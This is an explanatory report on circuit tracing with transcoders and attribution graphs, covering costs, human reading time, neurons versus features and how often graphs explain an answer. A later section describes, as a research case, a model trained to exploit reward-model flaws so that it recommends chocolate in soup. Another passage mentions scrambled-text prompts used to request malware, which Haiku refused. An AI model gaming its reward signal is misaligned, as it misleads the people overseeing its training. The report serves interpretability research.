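Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, two weeks after the launch, according to Lin. Lindsey and colleagues put the total at over 7,000 in a joint post with other organisations that August. About two thirds of those graphs therefore date from the first two weeks, when many people were probably trying out a new tool. Neuronpedia's home page in late November 2026 gives no newer graph total, but it lists the size of the site's collection as more than 50 million searchable features and other vectors.

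These totals count every graph the site generated, including those people opened briefly and closed. Neither source reports how many graphs people labelled, let alone tested by steering. The number labelled is probably much smaller, since Hanna and colleagues describe labelling features and building supernodes as "highly manual processes".

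## What does it take to trace another open-weight model?

Tracing a model through features requires its published parameters and a transcoder trained for each of its MLP layers. People can therefore study a model this way only if someone has trained its transcoders. When Decode Research released the circuit-tracer library's NNsight option, it noted that the option still requires transcoders.

Tracing a new model also involves two smaller jobs. The user has to tell the library where in the model's code to find the parts it reads and changes, and has to provide feature files, which hold the texts on which each feature is most active. Without these files, the library can compute a graph but not display it, as was the case for most Gemma 3 models when the library first supported them in January 2026.

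### Which models have transcoders

The largest public collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December. It covers the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3. Every layer has transcoders with about 16,000 and about 256,000 features, at two levels of sparsity, with and without a skip connection (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

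The transcoders for the instruction-tuned models were initialized from the pretrained models' transcoders, because earlier work at DeepMind had found that most features carry over. They were then trained further on chats in which Gemma had written the replies. Covering a new version of an already covered model therefore takes less training than covering a new model.

These are the main public sets that work with the library, according to the documentation by Hanna and colleagues and the release notes:

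| Model | Sizes with per-layer transcoders | Sizes with cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 2B |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 270M, 1B |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 8B | none |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 1B |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | none |
| GPT-OSS | none | 20B |

Some researchers train transcoders for a single study and then publish them. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compares seven models, three of which are Qwen-3 models that already had transcoders. The other four are Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Granite 3.3 8B. The paper comes with newly trained transcoders, which presumably cover some or all of these four. Other researchers reuse existing transcoders. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, uses the Qwen-3 set.

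No model in the table has more than 27 billion parameters, and only GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP layer into many groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that most leading open models now work this way. They advise using transcoders with at least about four times as many features as the layer has neurons. They conclude that this practically rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which have a great many neurons.

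Yang and colleagues showed with their vision–language model that the method also works beyond text. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to the image diffusion model FLUX.1[schnell], using transcoders that take into account the current step of image generation.

### Which kind of transcoder explains more

The fullest comparison of transcoder designs is in the five organisations' joint post of August 2025. Lindsey and colleagues trained many kinds of transcoders on GPT-2, repeated part of the work on Llama 3.2 1B, and compared replacement scores at equal sparsity. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, though the researchers describe per-layer transcoders as "not dramatically worse". The choice of activation function mattered less.

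Lindsey and colleagues had hoped that skip connections, the direct linear links from input to output, would give per-layer transcoders some of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders with less compute. On GPT-2 these links reduced the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. But the replacement score didn't improve and was usually lower. They suspect that skip connections carry errors from earlier layers forward. What a link carries helps lower the reconstruction error even if it didn't come from features, but the replacement score counts only the part that did. On Llama they saw some benefit, but less than from cross-layer transcoders.

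Another experiment showed that a replacement model can become better at prediction while explaining less. Transcoder training normally ignores what the whole replacement model goes on to predict. Lindsey and colleagues gave a set of GPT-2 transcoders some extra training, known as end-to-end tuning, that also rewarded the replacement model for matching the original's output probabilities. The measurements before and after were:

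| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (how far the output probabilities are from the original's) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Share of variation in MLP outputs that the transcoders miss | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The score may have fallen because the transcoders learned to cancel out one another's errors, which would help prediction without putting more of the computation into features. The fall is small and comes from one set-up. Lindsey and colleagues think a different balance between the two goals might have avoided it, but they did not pursue the idea. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training library, reports that trying to optimise the replacement score directly gave unstable, noisy results. Developers therefore still train mainly on reconstruction error, which correlates with the replacement score within a given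 design.

In the joint post, Lindsey and colleagues also recommend training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should show, then pruning. This gives better results than training transcoders to be as sparse as the final graph.

A high replacement score doesn't guarantee that a cross-layer transcoder follows the model's own steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two public cross-layer transcoders and found that features that write more heavily to later layers tend to be less similar to any of the model's neurons, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They read this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer links are not faithful to the original computation. The evidence is weak by itself, because a feature that correctly combined the work of neurons in several layers would also differ from each of them. But it adds to the concern raised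 by the Copenhagen graph, where the cross-layer version skipped a chain of steps that the model may use.

### Where the cost comes from

A per-layer transcoder needs one decoder matrix for each layer, holding the patterns its features write. In a cross-layer transcoder, features in the first of L layers need L such matrices, those in the second need L − 1, and so on down to one. With F features per layer and a residual stream d numbers wide, the total is

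decoder weights = F · d · L(L + 1) / 2

and so it grows roughly with the square of the depth. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. With 65,536 features per layer, a cross-layer transcoder for it has 136 decoder matrices and about 18 billion decoder weights, some 15 times as many weights as the model itself. Per-layer transcoders with the same features would have 16 matrices and 2 billion weights. If the model had 32 layers, the cross-layer version would need 528 matrices.

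Training takes several times as much memory as the weights alone. The usual training algorithm, Adam, stores two extra numbers for every weight. Lindsey and colleagues found that they could store the weights at 16-bit precision, but the extra numbers generally had to stay at 32 bits to keep training stable. For 18 billion weights, the extra numbers take up about 146 gigabytes, more than one Nvidia H100 processor can hold. Per-layer transcoders can be trained a few layers at a time, but a cross-layer transcoder must have all its layers in memory at once.

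The training data also takes up a lot of storage, because a transcoder learns from the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers on a large amount of text. For Llama 3.2 1B, each token produces two lists of 2,048 numbers in each of 16 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 131 kilobytes per token. The text of a billion tokens would fit on a memory stick, but the numbers take up about 131 terabytes, which agrees with the joint post's figure of more than 130 terabytes.

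McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind computed only with the active features, so computation grew roughly linearly with depth rather than quadratically, and they spread the decoder weights over many processors. They also initialised each cross-layer transcoder from trained per-layer ones. Joining these directly produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often have features for the same concept, so they went through the layers in order and avoided features that closely matched one they had already chosen. Even so, they released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

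### Training with fewer resources

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, avoids the storage problem in its clt-training library by computing the model's activity during training and discarding it after use. In August 2025, Neuronpedia recommended the library for people with few graphics processors. Developers usually shuffle tokens from different texts, but the library can't do this. That may not matter much, since Lindsey and colleagues found that training without shuffling was less stable but produced transcoders of almost the same quality.

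The library also reduces the traffic between processors. Each processor identifies the active features in its share and sends only those features and their values to the others. Each then computes its own slice of the output. In a test on four processors, this method reached 48 per cent of the theoretical computing speed, compared with 40 per cent when each processor kept its features to itself and the processors added their full outputs together at the end.

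CLT-Forge, the library by Draye and colleagues, rounds each number to 8 bits and compresses the result before storing it. This reduced the data for 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to about 4, but the rounding introduces an error of 12.5 per cent. Creating the store takes time, so it is worthwhile only if training reads the same data several times. The library also spreads the features over several processors. When few enough features are active, it automatically switches to a method that reads only the decoder weights of those features.

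With this set-up, they trained a cross-layer transcoder of the size used in the calculation above for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their transcoders. CLT-Forge can also use a language model to describe the features, and it passes the finished transcoder to circuit-tracer to compute graphs.

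A university group can run one machine for 17 hours. Larger models are harder because they have more layers, a wider residual stream and usually more features per layer, and these increases multiply the compute needed for training. Draye and colleagues list this compute requirement as a limitation and leave cross-layer transcoders for larger models to future work.

### Tracing neurons instead

MLP neurons are already part of the model, so tracing them requires no transcoder. A graph that keeps all of them also has no error nodes. In transcoder graphs, these nodes often stop a reader from following a path back to the prompt. But there are many neurons, and researchers long assumed that a circuit made of them would be too large and muddled to read.

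Arora and colleagues tested the first part of this assumption in January 2026 on subject–verb agreement. After a beginning such as "The athlete that the managers", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "like" to "likes". They ranked the neurons by their effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the preference, and setting those 200 to their averages instead removed almost all of it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

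Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, many researchers had used the MLP's output values, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual method for estimating each unit's effect was noisy and needed several backward passes. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear steps, including the neurons' activation function, and needs only one backward pass.

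They also tested neurons on 50 questions like the Dallas one. In most of them, a single neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. An automatic description had linked this neuron to the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, so their result doesn't show that neurons match transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski later compared neurons with transcoders, and the outcome depends on the measure. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs from DeepMind's transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs from neurons, but graphs from top-k transcoders did not. However, a replacement model that kept only the strongest neurons, with one linear map per layer trained to correct the output, matched the original model's predictions more closely than a transcoder-based one did. Given the end-to-end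 tuning experiment, good prediction alone is a poor reason to prefer neurons.

Their more serious challenge to transcoders is that two training runs can produce mostly different features. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder. The layer has 20,480 neurons if one counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and about half of the matching features nearly coincided with one of these. Many of the other features stayed close to their random starting values. A graph made with a transcoder from another run could therefore contain quite different features, whereas the model's neurons would be the same.

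### Can people read neurons?

In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published evidence that the second part of the assumption is also too pessimistic. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations on each run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have either a single role or a dominant one.

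AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it, and Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways:

- A language model that had only the description could tell a passage on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- A language model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values into the model repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
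- A language model used the description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. The second is more convincing, since a vague description would not be enough to identify which tokens in a passage matter.

Older studies found far fewer interpretable neurons. In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability in Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.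 Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and to changes in how developers build models. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on how broadly one defines a job and how weak an activation one counts.

People who prefer learned features can accept most of these findings but object that they mainly concern strong activations. An average loss of 2.9 per cent could hide cases where weaker activations, whose meanings are more mixed, matter a great deal. Shabalin and Piotrowski give an example from Gemma 3 4B, which they asked to translate the Russian word for "red". At layer 22, the model used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder combined the activity of small groups of neurons into cleaner features, some specific to "red".

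Dunefsky and colleagues originally argued that one feature can involve many neurons, which also implies that neuron circuits will be too large to understand. Arora and colleagues partly agree, saying that a reasonably complete neuron circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their later pipeline, ADAG, groups and describes the neurons automatically to address this.

Neurons are therefore the obvious choice for a model that has no transcoders, and perhaps for most mixture-of-experts models. For models with good transcoders, such as Gemma 3, features still work better for narrow concepts and early layers. Someone studying such a model can also trace both neurons and features and check whether the explanation holds for both. Neuronpedia already lists MLP neurons as a source alongside its sets of learned features.

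### What wider coverage makes possible: planning in Qwen-3

With transcoders for several sizes of the same model, researchers can study at what size a mechanism first appears. Hanna and Ameisen did this for latent planning, in which a model prepares for a later word without writing down a plan. To count as planning, the model must have an internal representation of the later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must also cause it to write a suitable lead-up (backward planning). Predicting the later word from the model's internal activity is not enough, because a model that always produced the same word would pass that test without planning.

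The Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a" rather than "an", even before nouns such as "accountant". Accuracy on prompts that require "an" rose with model size and exceeded 80 per cent only in the 14-billion-parameter model. Behavioural tests could have shown this pattern without any circuit tracing.

The graphs showed that the mid-sized models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also had features for the planned noun, but far fewer were active when they chose the wrong article than when they chose the right one. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where it was correct. Strengthening them helped, but strengthening randomly chosen features did not. The mid-sized models therefore seem to have an early, unreliable form of the same mechanism.

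Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found that it chose the word "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line of verse to end with it. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines and had each Qwen-3 model write the second line. In the larger models, features for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed these features and strengthened features for a different sound, the 14-billion-parameter model ended its line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This is a substantial effect, because the model rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time without steering.

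To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word of each steered line and found that the rest was no better a lead-up to the new rhyme than the original line had been. The models carried the rhyme forward but mostly didn't adapt the rest of the line to it. The simple rule used to find the rhyme features misses a fair number of them, so the steering may have been weaker than it could have been. Hanna and Ameisen also found occasional signs of planning over a few words, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

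Hanna and Ameisen's experiments took about one day on a single large processor and about 3 terabytes of disk space, using transcoders that were already trained. But they could study only one model family, Qwen-3, because they knew of no transcoders for similarly capable models from other developers. We therefore can't tell from their results whether planning depends on model size in general or on how Alibaba trained Qwen-3. They suggest neurons as one way to compare families. Another option is now Gemma Scope 2, which includes transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

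## How many hours of human work does one graph take?

Published estimates for a short prompt range from one hour to "a few hours". They all come from experienced people describing their own work, or from papers that repeat those descriptions. Nobody appears to have timed people reading graphs in a controlled study.

### Where the estimates come from

Anthropic published two estimates on 27 March 2025. In its announcement, it wrote that understanding the circuits took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of tens of words. In the accompanying paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and that "the overall picture is usually clear within 1–2 hours".

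This second estimate applies only when the method works, and testing the hypothesis afterwards can take longer. If Anthropic's "few hours" include testing, the two estimates agree, but the company doesn't say whether they do. Neither estimate includes time spent on graphs that turn out to explain little. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts, so each useful explanation must have taken them more than one or two hours on average.

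In the later paper *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) repeat the estimate without these conditions. Citing Lindsey and colleagues, they write that fully annotating a graph can take "one to two researcher-hours". But a reader can get the overall picture without labelling every relevant feature. Patel and colleagues also use the figure to show how laborious grouping features is, whereas the original estimate covers the whole investigation up to the tests.

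Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, put the time at about two hours per prompt for an experienced circuit tracer. They cite a 2025 publication by Lindsey and others, but not the paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The wording about an experienced circuit tracer comes from a Neuronpedia video podcast, so this figure is also an estimate, not a measurement. The four published figures therefore rest on at most three estimates, two of which came from the same team on the same day.

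In the joint post that five organisations published on Neuronpedia in August 2025, Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey listed measuring reading time as an open problem. They wanted to compare tools by how long researchers take to get from noticing a new behaviour to finding and validating a correct explanation. Correctness matters because a person who finishes in an hour with the wrong labels hasn't saved any time. None of the published estimates takes errors into account.

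### What readers spend the time on

None of these sources breaks the hours down by step, but the size of the graphs gives some idea of the work involved. According to Birardi and Paulo, a graph of a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features. They cite the two Anthropic papers for this range, but those papers trace other models, so the range probably reflects Birardi and Paulo's own experience. Two hours spread evenly over 600 features would allow 12 seconds for each, and over 5,000 features, less than a second and a half.

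Readers must therefore skip most of the graph. Patel and colleagues examined 15 graphs that people had annotated for the circuit-tracer library. On average, the annotators had grouped 34 features into between six and seven supernodes. Patel and colleagues also made pruned graphs for comparison, which had about 585 features on average. Two hours would allow about three and a half minutes for each of the 34 features, enough to look at some example texts and think about them.

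Skipping features makes the explanation less complete. Birardi and Paulo report a replacement score of 0.30 for the human-labelled part of the Dallas graph, so less than a third of the influence on the answer starts at the prompt and passes only through nodes the annotators kept. Explaining more would require inspecting more features, so the hours per graph depend partly on when the reader decides to stop.

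Ameisen and colleagues found that the easiest features to label were those in early layers that respond to a particular word and those in late layers that promote one. Features in the middle layers are often more abstract, so a reader may have to look at the features they connect to as well as the usual example texts and promoted tokens. Longer prompts add nodes, but not always more features to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues often saw the same feature active at many neighbouring positions, with similar connections at each.

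When Anthropic's 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", a reader of the graph can group three features for different forms of the word "digital" as one, because only the initial D matters. No fixed rule covers all such decisions. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped features by the texts that activate them and sometimes by their connections, depending on what they wanted to show.

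Larger transcoders can make this step longer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder may leave less of the computation in error nodes, but it also splits one concept into more features, which the reader then has to group.

A good name for a feature depends on the prompt. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning is irrelevant to the Dallas question but could matter for another prompt, so readers can't always reuse names from other graphs. However, the number of names needed grows more slowly than the number of features. When Patel and colleagues had a language model group all the features in a graph instead of only the 50 most influential,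 the average number of grouped features rose from 27 to 208, while the average number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3.

**Following paths.** Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes to the answer on almost every prompt. They also found many features with an obvious role, such as indicating that an arithmetic prompt is about numbers, which a reader has to recognise before ignoring. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so this is probably the step where the work grows fastest with graph size.

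**Designing and running tests.** The reader has to choose which groups to change, in which layers and how strongly. In the "DAG" example, Ameisen and colleagues set a group that promotes the letter A to the negative of its original activation, and the output hardly changed. The output did change when they set the group to minus five times its original activation. Each run is quick, but one group may need several runs, and checking more claims takes more tests.

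Some tests also require a second graph. To replace Texas with California, Lindsey and colleagues had to find the features that stood for California, so they traced the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and repeated the labelling and grouping.

This table sets out how each step is likely to grow. It is an inference from these descriptions, not a set of measurements:

| Step | With more features in the graph | With a longer prompt |
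|---|---|---|
| Inspecting features | Grows roughly in proportion, unless the reader skips more | Grows more slowly if the same features recur |
| Grouping | Grows, especially if the features are very specific | Grows with the number of positions to compare |
| Naming | Grows little | Grows if the text introduces new concepts |
| Following paths | Probably grows fastest | Grows with the number of links between positions |
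| Designing and running tests | Grows little if the groups stay the same | Grows with the number of groups and positions |

Longer answers also take more work. A graph explains the model's choice at one position, so explaining every token of a 50-token answer would take 50 graphs, or 100 hours at two hours each. A researcher would in practice pick the few tokens that matter most. Anthropic wrote that it would need to improve both the method and how people make sense of the results to handle the thousands of words in a modern model's chain of thought.

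### Human hours and machine hours

Users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025. At two hours each, reading all of them would take 14,000 hours, or about eight person-years if a full-time employee works about 1,750 hours a year. The total would be four person-years at one hour per graph and twelve at three hours. Many were probably trials or near-copies that nobody needed to read closely, but the calculation also leaves out most of the testing.

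Neuronpedia advertises that users can generate graphs "instantly". Even if each graph took a minute, one machine could produce all 7,000 in less than five days.

Training the transcoder takes much longer than generating a graph, but developers only have to do it once. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 processor. At two hours per graph, people would spend as long reading 105 graphs, and an hour of a researcher's time costs far more than an hour on a processor.

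Without a graph, a researcher has to guess how the model produces an answer, build a test for that guess and start again if it fails. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the two difficulties multiply, because the harder it is to guess correctly, the more tests the researcher has to build. They say that reading a graph takes drastically less time than starting from scratch. Two hours per graph may therefore be worthwhile for someone studying one puzzling answer, but it is too long for someone who wants to survey thousands.

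### Making readers faster

One response is to improve the interface and let people practise. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graph data of little use and count their interactive interface among their main contributions, though they warn that it takes some time to learn. They estimate that spotting key mechanisms takes ten minutes, which suggests that a skilled person with good tools can get a first impression quickly.

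People outside Anthropic may need longer than the estimated one to two hours. That estimate applies to people who had developed the method and had internal analysis tools, some of which Ameisen and colleagues left out of the simplified interface they released. Neuronpedia has since added automatic descriptions, steering and scores for the reader's subgraph. These should all save time, but we can't tell how much without reading times from before and after the changes.

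Reading each graph faster would not be enough for a large survey. Even at ten minutes per graph, one person would need about eight months of full-time work to read the 7,000 graphs, and would have only first impressions rather than tested explanations.

### Handing steps over to software

The other response is to automate some of the steps. In an early attempt, Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically by the patterns they write and by their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They also found that labels written by people were generally more reliable than automatic ones. The joint post of August 2025 still listed the automation of grouping, path-following and testing as an open question.

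In 2026 two teams reported progress on labelling and grouping features. Patel and colleagues gave both tasks to GPT-5 mini, for about 5 to 60 cents per graph, while Birardi and Paulo used fixed rules. Patel and colleagues note that their grouping ignores each feature's layer and position, and the connections between features. With either approach, a person would still have to follow the paths, form a hypothesis and test it.

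How much time automatic labelling and grouping would save depends on what share of the reading those steps take, which nobody has measured. If they take half of a two-hour reading, automating them perfectly would save one hour per graph, and the 7,000 graphs would still take four person-years. The saving would be smaller if the reader had to check the automatic labels.

To study thousands of graphs, researchers would therefore have to automate the later steps too, or find a way to choose which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues tried the second option on 1,000 graphs by having a language model rate the annotated graphs, and then reviewed only ten themselves. At two hours per graph, this takes 20 hours of reading instead of 2,000.

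## For what fraction of prompts does a graph explain the answer?

The usual answer is about a quarter, and it comes from one sentence in Anthropic's March 2025 paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", but added that the fraction was hard to quantify precisely.

The people who developed the method also chose the prompts and judged the results. They gave their estimate without saying how many prompts they tried or what counted as "satisfying". The estimate is also for a private model, which they traced with an unusually large transcoder and internal tools, so users of open-weight models could succeed more or less often.

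The paper's case studies all come from the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues call them "a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". A behaviour that depends mainly on attention, for example, had little chance of being included. Lindsey and colleagues offer the cases to prove that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, not to show how common they are. They write that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

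When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku plans its rhymes, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word, or Haiku may not have planned at all. The overall success rate is ambiguous in the same way. If a reader finds no clear mechanism in a graph, the tool may have missed it, or the model may not have used one.

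### What counts as success

A graph can succeed in three ways: it can have few errors, a person can find a clear explanation in it, and steering experiments can support that explanation. Many graphs succeed in one way and fail in another.

The replacement and completeness scores measure only errors, and the frozen attention patterns don't count as errors. A graph could therefore have a perfect replacement score and still leave out the decisive step. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a version retrained to use less attention. The transcoders for both versions had replacement scores above 0.8, even though in one example the ordinary model used more than 40 attention heads (the separate units that make up attention layers) for work that the retrained one did with five.

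The Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B has the opposite problem. The part that people labelled has a replacement score of only 0.30, yet the explanation is clear, and replacing Texas with California changes the answer roughly as expected.

An explanation can also pass a coarse steering test and fail a finer one. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but ending in the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. These results support the claim that the paths are separate, but not the more exact claim that Haiku adds the remaining digit to itself.

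A successful steering test also doesn't show that the explanation covers most of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When a user asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, ordinary recipe features contributed most of the push towards this answer, and features for the reward models' flaws contributed only a little. But suppressing the flaw features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". A reader who had labelled only that weak path would have passed the test while missing the stronger ones.

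Steering tests are also often lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In a stricter test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over later layers, so short paths in a graph are probably more trustworthy than long ones.

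"Satisfying insight" presumably means the researchers found a clear explanation. They tested their published cases by steering, but they don't say whether every prompt counted in the one-quarter estimate passed such a test, so the share of prompts with a confirmed explanation could be lower.

### Evidence from open-weight models

Later studies of open-weight models mostly don't measure this fraction. In the August 2025 post by five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups had reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. They write that "in many cases" there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits, but they don't give a number.

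*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) is more systematic but covers only errors. It introduces a cross-layer transcoder that can divide its active features unevenly between layers, and compares four designs on the same 100 prompts. With 360 active features per token, the new design scored on average 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a cross-layer transcoder that picks its active features separately in each layer. We can't convert these averages into a success rate without knowing how the scores vary between prompts and how high a score must be for a person to make sense of the graph.

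*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses more realistic tasks. It examines 57 wrong answers from benchmarks, of which 21 are about following instructions, 19 about programming and 17 about mathematics. It analyses the graphs of 23 of these in detail, but those 23 were one category of failure selected for closer study, so 40 per cent is not a success rate. Structural differences between the graphs did not sort the failures into clearly separate groups, so a program can't easily identify what went wrong from a graph's shape alone.

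The search of 1,000 graphs by Patel and colleagues doesn't provide a success rate either, because they reviewed only ten of the graphs themselves.

### The cost of one insight

If reading a graph takes two hours and one graph in four is useful, each insight takes eight hours:

2 hours per graph ÷ 0.25 insights per graph = 8 hours per insight

This is only an illustration, since the two-hour estimate comes from Birardi and Paulo's study of Gemma-2-2B and the success rate comes from Anthropic's work on Haiku.

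The calculation also assumes that failed graphs take as long to read as successful ones. If readers could recognise a failed graph in ten minutes, about as long as a trained reader needs to spot key mechanisms, three failures would add half an hour, and an insight would take two and a half hours. If they kept searching the failed graphs for an explanation, an insight could take more than eight hours.

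At two hours per graph, an insight would take four hours if half the graphs were useful and 20 hours if only one in ten were. Someone investigating a particular failure of a model will probably have a lower success rate than researchers who know what the method handles well and can choose prompts to suit it.

### Why graphs fail

One cause is error nodes, because a reader can't trace a path back past them. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the one for its small research model.

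Such errors compound along a path. If every node got 15 per cent of its input from error nodes, 72 per cent of the influence would still be traceable two steps back from the output, but only 32 per cent after seven steps. This helps explain why per-layer transcoders, whose paths are longer, have lower replacement scores. Ameisen and colleagues also describe "chain-breaking", in which a transcoder lacks one feature in a long chain of similar ones, so a reader can't follow the chain further back.

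Unusual text makes this worse, because little of the transcoder's training data resembles it. In one example, a user used scrambled words and random capital letters to ask Haiku to write malware, and Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace how Haiku had recognised the request as harmful.

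Earlier work suggests that the errors matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, discusses circuits that Marks and colleagues built from sparse autoencoder features. Removing certain error nodes severely disrupted the model. The smaller circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model.

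Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Ameisen and colleagues describe a more complicated case, in which Haiku was given three options for the year the Second World War ended and correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the options, but did not show why the model had attended to B and not to A or C. Ameisen and colleagues searched manually and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and steering confirmed that these features are crucial. They report "many cases" in which the lack of attention information made their graphs essentially useless.

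Features can also matter by being inactive. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If Haiku invents facts about someone it doesn't know, we need to find out why the "can't answer" features were off. But a graph contains only active features, so these don't appear in it. A researcher who suspects a particular inactive feature can add it, but there are tens of millions of candidates. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed them down by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the unknown "Michael Batkin", and looking only at features that were active in at least one of the two. This works if the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt.

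Long prompts are difficult mainly because their graphs are large. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 and a 1,000-token prompt has about 235,000. The longer prompt has about 2,500 times as many possible edges. The reader can either accept a larger graph or prune more heavily, which leaves more of the computation unexplained.

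### Addition as a lookup table

A transcoder can also reproduce a model's outputs accurately while breaking up the structure behind them. In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues cite other researchers' evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, somewhat like turning the hands of a clock. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain features for particular combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, like entries in a lookup table. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its geometry.

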